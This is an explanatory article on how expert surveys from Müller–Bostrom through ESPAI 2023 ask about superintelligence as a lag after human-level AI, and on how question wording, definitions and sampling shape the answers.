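# Asking about superintelligence as a lag after human-level AI rather than as a calendar date

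## What the lag question asks, and why surveys use it

Human-level AI is AI that can do people's work about as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI that greatly surpasses people across most or all professions. Several well-known surveys of AI researchers asked respondents to assume that human-level AI will exist at some point, and then to say how likely superintelligence is within 2 years, and within 30 years, of that point. The surveys did not ask for the calendar year in which superintelligence would arrive.

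Later surveys have stayed close to the wording used by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and got 170 responses. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, used a new term, "high-level machine intelligence" or HLMI, for a machine that could do most human jobs "at least as well as a typical human". In their third question, they asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist one day and to give the probability that "within (2 years / 30 years) thereafter" there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". Respondents picked a percentage for each period from a menu that started at 0%.

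A lag question asks about the time between the arrival of human-level AI and the arrival of superintelligence. A date question asks for the year something will happen, or for the probability that it will happen by a given year. In 2016, Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, had a date question about superintelligence sent to 193 fellows of the AI association AAAI. *Etzioni 2016 survey*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, gives the wording. After a definition taken from Bostrom, the fellows were asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Etzioni reported the answers in four bins: the next 10 years, 10 to 25 years, more than 25 years, and never. A fellow might have answered "never" because she thought superintelligence impossible or because she thought even human-level AI impossible, and nobody could tell which from her answer.

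Müller and Bostrom asked a date question about HLMI just before the lag question. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of HLMI existing, or ticked a box marked "never". They did not have to name a year for superintelligence.

### What kind of number the answer is

The answer to a lag question is a conditional probability, meaning the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. Let H stand for "HLMI exists at some point" and S for "superintelligence exists within 30 years of HLMI". Then

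P(S | H) = P(S and H) / P(H)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that HLMI will ever exist, and a 30% chance that it will exist and that superintelligence will follow within 30 years of it. That person should enter the conditional probability, 30/40 or 75%, which leaves out the 60% chance that HLMI never comes.

Lena, an invented robotics researcher, filled in the survey in 2013. She thinks human-level AI is very hard, so she gives it a 10% chance by 2070 and a 50% chance by 2200, and ticks "never" when asked for the year by which the chance reaches 90%. But she also thinks a machine able to do her job would have successors far better than her within a year or so. She therefore gives superintelligence a 60% chance within 2 years of human-level AI and a 90% chance within 30 years of it. Her answers are consistent: if superintelligence has to come after human-level AI, she can give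 it at most a 10% chance by 2070 and still give it a 90% chance within 30 years of human-level AI.

Judged only by her lag answers, Lena would look like an enthusiast, indistinguishable from a colleague who expected HLMI by 2025. Etzioni's question would instead have hidden her view of the lag. She would probably have chosen "more than 25 years", the same answer as people who think human-level AI is close but that superintelligence will take another century.

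Bostrom's published views have followed much the same pattern as Lena's. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) argued that superintelligence will come soon after human-level AI. In a postscript added in 2008, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, Bostrom (2009) wrote that human-level AI might take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries, and that the step from there to superintelligence was "likely to be much quicker".

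Date questions and lag questions both ask for points on a cumulative probability curve, which shows the probability that an event has happened by each moment. The curve can rise or stay flat but never fall, and it levels off below 100% for someone who thinks the event may never happen. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey that used a stricter definition of HLMI. Averaged over respondents, the curve for HLMI passes 10% nine years after the survey and 50% after 45 years. The curve for the lag question starts in the year HLMI arrives, whenever that may be, and respondents give its height at year 2 and at year 30. These two points don't determine the shape of the curve, so answers of 10% and 70% fit a sudden jump in year 3 as well as a slow climb over three decades.

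Müller and Bostrom also fixed the probability and asked for the year when the question was about HLMI, but fixed the number of years and asked for the probability when it was about superintelligence. This choice can affect the forecasts because people don't answer the two forms consistently. In the survey described in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), people asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance gave a median answer of 40 years, while those asked for its probability within 40 years gave a median of 30%. Fixing the years also produced more cautious forecasts for most of the other tasks and occupations. The lag question fixes the years too, so it may draw somewhat lower probabilities than the reverse form would imply, though the 2016 comparison did not cover superintelligence.

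Survey reports usually give the median answer, which is the middle one when all the answers are ranked. In the Müller–Bostrom survey, the median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040, while the average was 2081. The average was so much later because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 but none in the past, so a few very late answers pulled it up. Medians are easy to misread when the answers are probabilities. A median of 60% on a lag question means that the middle respondent entered 60%, not that 60% of respondents expect superintelligence.

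### Why the interval matters in itself

Interest in the interval comes from an old argument that machines as capable as people would help to build better machines. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists an early version by Alan Turing, who thought in 1951 that once machines began to think it "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its best-known form in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

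The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge added both a lag and a date to Good's argument. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that if people can create human equivalence in a machine, there is little doubt that they can construct something more intelligent "shortly thereafter". This claim about the lag could be true even if human equivalence took a thousand years. He also wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named calendar years because, as a critic had pointed out, AI enthusiasts had been making "thirty years from now" predictions for thirty years.

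Good's argument starts with a machine that already surpasses every human being, so it does not cover the stretch from human level up to that point. In 1998 Bostrom gave several reasons to expect fast progress over that stretch, besides AIs helping to build AIs. Investment would rise sharply once machines reached human level. Machines could copy skills directly from one another instead of training for them. Faster chips would also speed up a human-level program even if nobody improved the software. Bostrom assumed that processor speed doubles every 18 months. At that rate, the same program would run at least twice as fast after two years and about a million times faster after thirty. But he doubted that anyone could rely on the trend for more than about fifteen years. He also classed a very fast mind of ordinary human ability as only "weak superintelligence".

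By the time of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom was treating the length of the interval as a subject of its own. The passage from human level to superintelligence is commonly called "takeoff". *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives his three categories: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The length matters because a society has more ways to respond if it has decades rather than days.

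Bostrom's model of takeoff is a simple ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected this effort to increase after AI reached human level, first because people would invest more and later because the system would work on itself. After a point he called "crossover", most further improvement would come from the system's own work. He expected recalcitrance to hold steady or fall, and concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely.

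Much of the disagreement is about how close crossover is to human level. *Superintelligence 6* calls the argument unconvincing and uses Google to show why the feedback might be weak. If Google made its search engine 10% faster to use, the company would save only about 0.05% of its work, because its staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working time on searches. A product has to supply most of its maker's inputs before improvements begin to compound quickly. The guide also cites the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the rest of the world, and Kevin Kelly, who thought that faster thinking would soon have to wait for slower processes. A commenter on the guide disputed the idea that a new human-level system could leap ahead by reading the whole internet, arguing that it would surely have read most of it before reaching human level.

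A lag question is a coarse way to poll experts on this dispute. "Within 2 years" covers every fast takeoff and the quicker moderate ones, so a respondent who expects a week gives the same kind of answer as one who expects twenty months. Müller and Bostrom describe their 2-year result as bearing on "a fast takeoff", a much looser use of "fast" than in Bostrom's book.

AI Impacts kept the 2-year and 30-year periods when it ran its own survey with academic collaborators in 2016. It reports the lag question under the heading "Intelligence Explosion", alongside a question about whether global technological improvement would speed up dramatically, for instance tenfold, over the same two periods, and another about whether the feedback argument is broadly correct. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* lists the issues that prompted these questions, starting with whether progress will become "explosively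 fast" once AI research can itself be automated.

### What the designers said they wanted

Müller and Bostrom explain their choices in some detail, but mostly for the questionnaire as a whole. To get a high response rate, they kept it to four questions with simple choices, plus three about the respondent. They also wanted results they could compare with earlier polls, and wording that would not put off whole groups of possible respondents, since a survey that only believers answer gives biased results.

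The last aim shaped the vocabulary most. Müller and Bostrom avoided "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" because readers would connect those terms with particular camps, and avoided "human-level" because they expected it to provoke resistance. They therefore needed a new term and a definition based on what a machine can do. Their invitation asked people to reply "even (or especially)" if they found the exercise futile or misguided. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, still refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased, saying that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. Another expert objected that it was impossible for them to say what a "typical human" is, but eventually agreed to answer.

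None of these aims quite explains why the survey asks about superintelligence as a lag. Comparability with earlier surveys, if anything, favored dates. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, had asked 21 conference participants when AI would reach superhuman intelligence, and Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, had asked for the years by which human-level machine intelligence would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Müller and Bostrom do say that they wanted to learn how fast experts see these developments going. They also told invitees that the results would go into Bostrom's book, where the chapter on takeoff starts from the same question of how long superintelligence will take if and when human-level machine intelligence arrives. The simplest guess is that the survey took the form of the question from the theory, but they do not say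 so.

The lag form has other advantages, although we shouldn't assume the designers chose it for them. It lets an analyst compare two experts' views on the speed of takeoff even when their dates for human-level AI are a century apart. It also helps explain changes between repeated surveys. If the median date for superintelligence moved ten years closer between surveys, an analyst couldn't tell from that figure alone whether respondents now expected human-level AI sooner or a shorter lag after it.

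The lag question also gives skeptics about human-level AI something to answer. Seven of Müller and Bostrom's respondents ticked "never" for a 50% chance of HLMI. They would probably have answered "never" again if asked for a date for superintelligence, but with the lag question they could still say what they thought would happen if HLMI did arrive.

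## What researchers have answered since 2012

Researchers have answered the lag question in at least four surveys. In each, the median probability of superintelligence within 2 years of human-level AI was 10%. The median probability within 30 years ranged from 50% to 75%. Müller and Bostrom ran the first survey in 2012 and 2013. AI Impacts and its academic collaborators ran the other three, in 2016, 2022 and 2023, under the name Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI).

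| Survey | Responses to the survey as a whole | Median, 2 years | Median, 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller–Bostrom, all groups | 170 of 549 (31%) | 10% | 75% |
| – Philosophy and Theory of AI conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 10% | 60% |
| – AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 15% | 90% |
| – Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 5% | 55% |
| – Most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 5% | 50% |
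| ESPAI 2016 | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | 10% | 50% |
| ESPAI 2022 | 738 of about 4,271 (17%) | 10% | 60% |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2,778 of 18,459 (15%) | 10% | 60% |

The four groups in the first survey had little in common. Müller and Bostrom describe the people from the Philosophy and Theory of AI conference as mostly theorists, often critical of claims that AI will progress easily. The second group had attended two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence. Most did technical work, and they agreed that the field should return to the goal of general AI. The third group were members of a Greek professional association for published AI researchers, and the fourth were the 100 most-cited living authors in the field. A few people belonged to more than one group and were counted in each, so the number of individuals may be slightly below 170.

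For the 2016 and 2022 ESPAI surveys, AI Impacts contacted people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two main machine learning conferences. In 2023 it added four more leading AI venues. Each respondent received only some of the questions, so far fewer people answered the lag question than took the survey. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 282 people answered it that year, about a tenth of the respondents. That is less than twice the number of respondents in Müller and Bostrom's survey, although the 2023 survey had sixteen times as many overall. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the medians for 2016 and 2022 but not how many people answered the question in either year.

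AI Impacts also changed the wording. Its respondents assumed that "HLMI will exist at some point" and gave the chance of machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions", defined as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper", within two years and within thirty years of that point. Müller and Bostrom had asked about machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. The new target was harder to reach because it covered all professions, but easier because a machine that worked no better than people would count if it were vastly cheaper. AI Impacts also used a stricter definition of HLMI, so both the start and the end of the interval changed.

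*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the main paper on the 2016 survey, describes the question as one about AI that performs "vastly better than humans in all tasks". It leaves out the question's wording about cost, so someone who read only that paper would think respondents judged ability alone.

### How widely the answers spread

Müller and Bostrom give means and standard deviations as well as medians. The mean probability given for superintelligence within 2 years of human-level AI was 19%, almost double the median of 10%. For within 30 years, the mean was 62%, well below the median of 75%.

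Half of the respondents gave a 10% or lower chance of superintelligence within 2 years of human-level AI. For the overall mean to reach 19%, the other half must have averaged at least 28%. So a fairly large minority took a quick transition seriously, which the median alone doesn't show.

The 30-year answers lean the other way. Half of the respondents gave 75% or more, and the mean was 62%. Even if everyone in the upper half had answered exactly 75%, the lower half would have averaged only 49%. If the upper half averaged 90%, which seems more likely, the lower half averaged 34%. Typical answers in the two halves were therefore far apart, and few respondents may have given an answer close to the mean.

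Answers to the 30-year question had a standard deviation (their typical distance from the mean) of 35 percentage points. They were more polarized than answers spread evenly from 0% to 100%, which would have a standard deviation of about 29 points, but less polarized than an even split between 0% and 100%, which would have one of 50. Answers to the 2-year question had a standard deviation of 24 points, and most were near the bottom of the scale.

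Müller and Bostrom write in their abstract that experts expect systems to move on to superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI. That is a fair description of the middle respondent but a poor one of the group as a whole. It also doesn't fit the most-cited authors, whose median estimate was an even chance of this happening within 30 years.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives the interquartile range of answers to the 2016 ESPAI. For the chance of superintelligence within 2 years of human-level AI, the range was 1% to 25%, meaning a quarter of respondents put the chance at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more. The median of 10% represents neither group well, because they have very different beliefs about how much warning people would have.

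### Who gave the higher answers

The largest difference in any of the results is between two groups in the first survey. The median respondent from the AGI conferences gave a 90% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of human-level AI, against 50% for the most-cited authors. The AGI group also had the highest response rate and supplied 72 of the 170 responses, so it strongly influenced the overall median of 75%. The medians of the other three groups were all from 50% to 60%, so the overall median without the AGI group would also be in that range.

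The ESPAI medians are in that range. The change in who answered could explain the entire fall from 75% in 2013 to 50% in 2016, without any growth in doubt among experts. AI Impacts surveyed published machine learning researchers, who resemble Müller and Bostrom's two technical groups much more than the AGI group. The changes in wording may also have contributed, though their net effect is hard to guess.

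It is less clear which group deserves more weight. The AGI conference-goers had probably thought longer about what follows human-level AI, but people who think general AI is unimportant or impossible have little reason to attend conferences about it. The most-cited authors had stronger research records, but only 29 of them answered. Müller and Bostrom drew the theory group and the AGI group, which together made up two-thirds of the responses, from conferences they had organized or hosted. They acknowledge that knowing the senders affected who replied.

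AI Impacts did more to avoid a self-selected sample. In 2016 it left the survey's subject out of the invitations and paid people to take part. The 2016 respondents came from similar regions to a random sample of people who had not replied, but they were somewhat more junior, with an average of 8.6 years in the field against 11.1, and had fewer citations. The same tendency appeared in 2023, when researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted.

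Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report on the 2022 and 2023 surveys together in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). They found that only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI, and take this as a sign that people with an ideological interest in the subject did not dominate the sample. That seems right, but the low figure also means that most answers to the lag question probably came from people who had given it little thought beforehand.

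### Changes between 2016 and 2023

The 30-year median rose from 50% in 2016 to 60% in 2022, but this may not be a real change. If 100 people had answered in each year, with answers spread evenly between 0% and 100%, each median would have a standard error of about 5 points. The difference between the medians would have a standard error of about 7 points, so a rise of 10 could easily happen by chance. People also tend to enter round numbers, so a few different answers can move the median from one round number to the next.

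In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a follow-up to the 2016 survey. AI Impacts does not treat it as part of the series because Zhang's team reworded many of the questions and changed the definition of HLMI.

The lack of change from 2022 to 2023 is more informative. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and the combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but the medians for the lag question stayed at 10% and 60%. Researchers apparently changed their views about when human-level AI would arrive, but not about how long superintelligence would take after that. With only 282 answers in 2023, the survey could have missed a small shift, but probably not one as large as the change in HLMI dates.

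### Two related questions

AI Impacts also asked about the feedback argument and about a dramatic speed-up in technological improvement, for instance a tenfold one. In all three surveys, the median probability of such a speed-up was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty years. In 2023, 298 people answered. Opinions on the two-year period again varied widely, with an interquartile range of 5% to 50% in 2016.

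The other question asked how likely the feedback argument was to be "broadly correct". In the version respondents read, once AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Respondents chose one of five probability bands.

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
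| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |

The median answer was "about even" each time, but only narrowly. In 2023, 47% of the 299 respondents chose one of the two lowest bands, so the median respondent's estimate was probably closer to 41% than to 60%. Only 29% thought the argument was likely or quite likely to be correct.

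The three sets of answers can fit together, although some of the combinations are odd. Respondents gave a tenfold speed-up a better chance than superintelligence over both periods. A single person who held both 30-year medians would have to see at least a 20% chance of a speed-up without superintelligence, since

P(speed-up without superintelligence) ≥ 80% − 60% = 20%

That is a reasonable view. A very large number of machines, each only slightly better than a human researcher, might make technology advance ten times as fast. Under the ESPAI wording, superintelligence also has to cover all professions, and a respondent might doubt that any machine could be vastly better than people at, for example, teaching small children.

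However, if the speed-up began ten years after HLMI, the remaining twenty years would bring as much progress as two centuries at the old rate. Anyone who was confident of the speed-up but doubtful about superintelligence would have to think that this much progress, with machines already better than people at every task, might still not produce superintelligence. Some respondents may believe this. Others might have changed an answer if they had seen both questions, but in 2023 each person received at most one of the three.

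The answers about the argument also look roughly consistent with the rest, because a probability in the forties for a speed-up within five years lies between the 20% for two years and the 80% for thirty. The comparison is loose, since the argument starts when AI does nearly all research and development, which may not be when HLMI arrives. Respondents were also judging whether the feedback "could" have this effect, which is a weaker claim than that it will.

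Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but thought one was a substantial possibility. This summarizes the answers well for the first few years after HLMI. By the median estimates, however, both a tenfold speed-up and superintelligence are more likely than not within thirty years, so the typical respondent seems to have expected large changes, but more slowly than in an explosion.

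### Surveys since 2023

No survey found so far from 2024, 2025 or 2026 repeats the lag question. One may exist, but the last large survey to ask it may well be the one from October 2023. The answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* can seem more recent than they are because the paper appeared in a journal in October 2025, two years after the latest of them were collected.

More recent surveys have focused on risks and policy. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This result doesn't show how long they expect the lag between human-level AI and superintelligence to be, since a person could favor a slowdown while expecting either a short lag or a long one. It is unclear whether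 the survey also included a question about the lag.

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes a survey in which a University College London team approached more than 4,000 researchers and concluded that the existential threat was not a general concern among them. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers and policymakers work on risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. Both are about what worries researchers, not how fast they think AI would advance past human level.

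Some recent studies also ask experts to make an assumption first, but a different one. MIT Sloan describes a study in which 272 experts rated the risks of AI under two scenarios. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a survey from May and June 2026 in which forecasters estimated the chances of various harms, in many cases under specified scenarios for AI progress. These answers can help show how much danger people attribute to fast progress. They can't replace the lag question, because the experts estimated harms, not when superintelligence would arrive.

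### What researchers said in interviews

Interviews from 2025 give newer evidence on the belief behind the lag question. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report on 40-to-60-minute conversations with 25 of the 182 researchers they invited. Seven worked at frontier AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI), and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

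The interviewers asked whether participants expected an intelligence explosion, defined as AI building better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. They did not ask for a probability or a number of years after human-level AI, so the interviews can't give a figure to compare with 10% or 60%.

In the interviews, participants also gave reasons for their views. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively, but 16 of the transcripts include some doubt about explosive growth on technical grounds. Eleven participants discussed computing power as a limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. One PhD student argued that nobody can reliably tell in advance which ideas will change a field, which makes it hard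 to train a model to produce them. Two others thought that AI would easily generate ideas and that the difficulty would be telling the good ones from the bad.

Only some of these doubts bear on the lag. AI Impacts defines HLMI as able to do every task better than human workers, including coming up with research ideas and judging them. Someone who thinks AI will struggle with originality therefore has a reason to expect HLMI late, but not a reason to expect slow progress once it exists. A shortage of computing power could slow progress after HLMI as well as before it, so it is a reason to give a lower probability on the lag question. The same is true of experiments that take a long time however clever the researcher is.

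The clearest division was between companies and universities. Most of the researchers at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research through steady improvements. Academics more often saw major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome, and they were more skeptical of explosive growth. But one of the fullest accounts of the optimistic view, in which AI searches through the many choices involved in training a model and keeps improving its own performance, came from a professor. And a researcher at a frontier company expected gradual change and objected to treating self-improvement as something that will suddenly start working one day.

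Participants offered several explanations for the split. People at the companies said that they discuss self-improving AI regularly and that their leaders encourage it. One also said that colleagues had seen a series of arguments against rapid progress turn out to be false. An academic said that raising the subject at a university can get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers themselves pointed out that people who believe strongly in rapid progress tend to leave universities for the companies. Skeptics added that the companies have a reason to exaggerate because they want to impress investors. Company researchers may therefore have better information, a stronger bias, or both, and it isn't possible to tell which from the interviews.

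The counts warrant some caution. Field and colleagues did not choose participants at random, and 10 of the 25 came through professional contacts or recommendations from other participants. The first author alone identified the themes in the transcripts, and the team used Anthropic's model Claude to sort participants' positions into categories for the charts. Errors from these methods may have changed the exact numbers, but the difference between two dismissals and sixteen expressions of doubt is too large for a few errors to erase.

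Still, the split between companies and universities resembles the one between the AGI conference-goers and the most-cited authors in 2012 and 2013. In both cases, rapid progress beyond human level seemed more plausible to people whose community often discusses it. In 2016, 82% of ESPAI respondents worked in academia, so if the pattern holds more widely, researchers at the leading companies would probably have given higher probabilities on the lag question than the ESPAI medians.

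In *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement from July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of progress accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories were self-selected and gave no probabilities. Someone could have signed whether they saw a 10% or a 90% chance of superintelligence within 2 years of human-level AI.

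## How the meaning of human-level AI changes the answer

The surveys describe the start and end of the lag in words that people can interpret differently. Two researchers who expect the same future can therefore give different answers if one places the start earlier or the end later. Because AI Impacts defined both points differently from Müller and Bostrom, its medians and theirs cover different stretches of AI progress.

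| | Müller–Bostrom survey | ESPAI |
|---|---|---|
| The clock starts when machines can | "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" | "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" |
| The clock stops when machine intelligence | "greatly surpasses the performance of any human in most professions" | is "vastly better than humans at all professions", meaning vastly more capable or vastly cheaper |

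If the end point stays the same, a more demanding definition of human-level AI shortens the lag because the lag starts later. A more demanding definition of superintelligence lengthens it. Amir, a hypothetical machine learning researcher, expects AI to match typical workers in most professions in 2040 and to greatly surpass every human in most professions in 2052. He expects it to do every task better and more cheaply than people in 2055, and to be vastly better at all professions in 2063.

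| Amir's lag | To Müller and Bostrom's superintelligence (2052) | To ESPAI's superintelligence (2063) |
|---|---|---|
| From Müller and Bostrom's HLMI (2040) | 12 years | 23 years |
| From ESPAI's HLMI (2055) | −3 years | 8 years |

Amir's forecasts stay the same, but his lag can range from minus 3 to 23 years depending on the definitions. Neither survey used the combination of definitions that gives a negative lag, but a reader can easily arrive at it by taking "human-level AI" from ESPAI and keeping a looser idea of superintelligence.

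### What counts as human level

Müller and Bostrom write that it might have been better for their definition of HLMI to say how many professions "most" meant, and whether it meant most professions or the professions that most working people do. A machine that could replace shop assistants, drivers, cleaners and office clerks would cover a large share of all workers but only a few entries in a list of occupations. Their summary of the results makes the definition even less clear by describing HLMI as "overall human ability".

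A 2018 survey suggests how much the meaning of "most" could matter. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports the answers of 164 people at three AI conferences to questions about the tasks that people are currently paid to do. The median respondent saw an even chance that AI systems would together be able to do 50% of these tasks within 10 years, 90% within 25 years and 99% within 50 years. By these medians, a respondent who took "most" to mean 90% would start counting the lag 15 years later than one who took it to mean half.

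"A typical human" is no clearer, and the expert who objected to the phrase had a point, because a typical human can't perform surgery. Read literally, the definition would count a machine as able to perform surgery even if it operated as badly as a person picked at random. Most respondents presumably thought of a typical surgeon, but the questionnaire didn't include that instruction.

In a 2016 study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of research on AI risk, Muehlhauser gave an example of a more exact definition. He defined HLMI as AI that could do 95% of the occupations that US government labor statisticians list. In each, it would perform at least as well as the median person paid to do the job, after no more than six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the cost. He added that people with other interests should choose other numbers. Someone studying the job market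 might want 70% of occupations at human cost, while someone worried about losing control of AI might look only at a few occupations, such as AI research and computer security, and ignore cost.

Müller and Bostrom's definition of human-level AI sets no limit on cost. A machine that did most jobs well for a thousand times a worker's wage would meet their definition but not AI Impacts' definition of HLMI, which requires machines to be cheaper than people. AI Impacts' HLMI is also well above human level in the ordinary sense. No human can do every task, and a machine that matched the surgeon, the plumber and the translator at their own work would still not qualify, because it has to be better than all of them. Reading the ESPAI medians as the time from "as good as us" to "far better than us" therefore leaves out the time machines take to get from matching people to HLMI.

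AI Impacts wrote of "unaided machines" in the plural, so a large collection of specialized machines could count as HLMI. Müller and Bostrom described a single system. Gruetzemacher's team asked about both and found only a modest difference. For 90% of tasks, the median was 25 years for a collection of systems and 32.5 years for one broadly capable system. For 99% of tasks, both medians were 50 years.

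### What counts as superintelligence

Müller and Bostrom's paper and their questionnaire word the end point slightly differently. The paper quotes the question as asking about a machine that greatly surpasses "every human" in most professions, but the questionnaire reproduced in its appendix has "any human". Most people would read "any human" as whichever human you choose, which means the same as "every human". But a hurried respondent, or one whose first language isn't English, could read it as at least one human, and HLMI would come close to surpassing at least one human on the first day. This misreading would raise both answers. It was probably rare, since the median for two years was low.

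"Greatly" and "vastly" are vaguer, and neither survey defined either word with a number. A chess program that wins 99 games out of 100 against the world champion is plainly far better at chess. It is much harder to say what a vastly better accountant would do, since an ordinary accountant already gets most tax returns right. In such professions, "vastly better" may have to mean faster or cheaper.

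The ESPAI wording allows for this by counting vastly cheaper machines as superintelligent, even if they are no more capable. Suppose that when HLMI arrives, a machine costs slightly less than a worker in every profession, and that its running costs then halve every two years. After about thirteen years the same machine, no more skilled than before, costs a hundredth as much as the worker. If a hundredfold saving counts as vast, the machine is then superintelligent under the ESPAI wording. Bostrom's warnings about machines that outthink their makers have little to do with this case, although a very large number of cheap human-level machines could change the world in other ways.

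If respondents had taken the words about cost literally, they might have given more than 60% for thirty years, since computing has usually become much cheaper over periods that long. Some may have expected robots to get cheaper more slowly than software, which matters because the end point includes professions that need hands. Others may have skipped the parenthesis. AI Impacts told people in 2022 that the survey would take about 15 minutes, which leaves little time for studying definitions.

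The word "all" has the opposite effect. For HLMI, AI Impacts told respondents to ignore aspects of a task where being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member. It did not repeat this instruction for superintelligence. Someone who thinks many people will always prefer a human priest could therefore accept HLMI and still give superintelligence a low probability, however long the lag.

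### Tasks, occupations and a gap of 69 years

ESPAI directly measures how much the description of human-level AI can change a forecast. AI Impacts asked some respondents when HLMI would arrive and asked others about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which "for any occupation, machines could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. HLMI is defined by tasks instead, but since an occupation is more or less a set of tasks, a machine that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation.

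The forecasts are nowhere near each other. Grace and colleagues combined the answers from each survey and got these years for an even chance.

| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| ESPAI 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is much smaller for the date with a 10% chance of arrival, which in 2023 was 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL. For the date with a 50% chance, asking about FAOL instead of HLMI made more difference than almost anything else the survey varied. Asking for years instead of probabilities moved the 2023 date for HLMI by 17 years, about a quarter of the gap between HLMI and FAOL.

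A straight line between the ESPAI medians for superintelligence, 10% within 2 years and 60% within 30 years, crosses 50% after about 24 years. Counting 24 years from HLMI puts superintelligence in 2071, and counting from FAOL puts it in 2140. These years are only illustrative, because nobody was asked for a lag after FAOL, the true curve may not be straight, and adding two medians is not a sound way to combine two uncertain forecasts. But the 69 years between them are almost three times as long as the lag itself, so a reader who wants a date for superintelligence would learn more from settling what "human-level" means than from estimating the lag more exactly.

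The figures also conflict with each other. ESPAI describes both superintelligence and FAOL in terms of professions, but HLMI in terms of tasks. Taken literally, the illustration implies that machines will be vastly better than people at all professions in 2071, but won't be both better and cheaper at all occupations until 2116. One person could hardly believe both, unless they expected superintelligent machines to cost more than human workers for another 45 years. Different people answered the HLMI and FAOL questions, so nobody need have contradicted themselves. But the typical respondent to the lag question can't have had the typical FAOL forecast in mind. Someone who expected professions to take 69 years longer than tasks would have put the chance of machines being vastly better at all professions within 30 years of HLMI far below 60%.

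Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest some possible explanations. Respondents may have taken HLMI and FAOL to be the same event and answered differently only because the question was asked differently, which would be a framing effect. Or they may have thought tasks and occupations were less closely connected than the definitions imply. A lawyer's job, for instance, might seem to involve more than drafting, research and advice, because somebody also has to decide what needs doing next.

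Grace and colleagues also point to two differences in the questionnaire. One is that AI Impacts told only the people who were asked about HLMI to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This could account for part of the gap. If a respondent saw a 20% chance of a disaster that ended AI research for good, her overall probability of FAOL would reach 50% only when her probability without a disaster reached 62.5%. On a slowly rising curve that might take many more years, though it would be surprising if it took the full 69 years of the gap.

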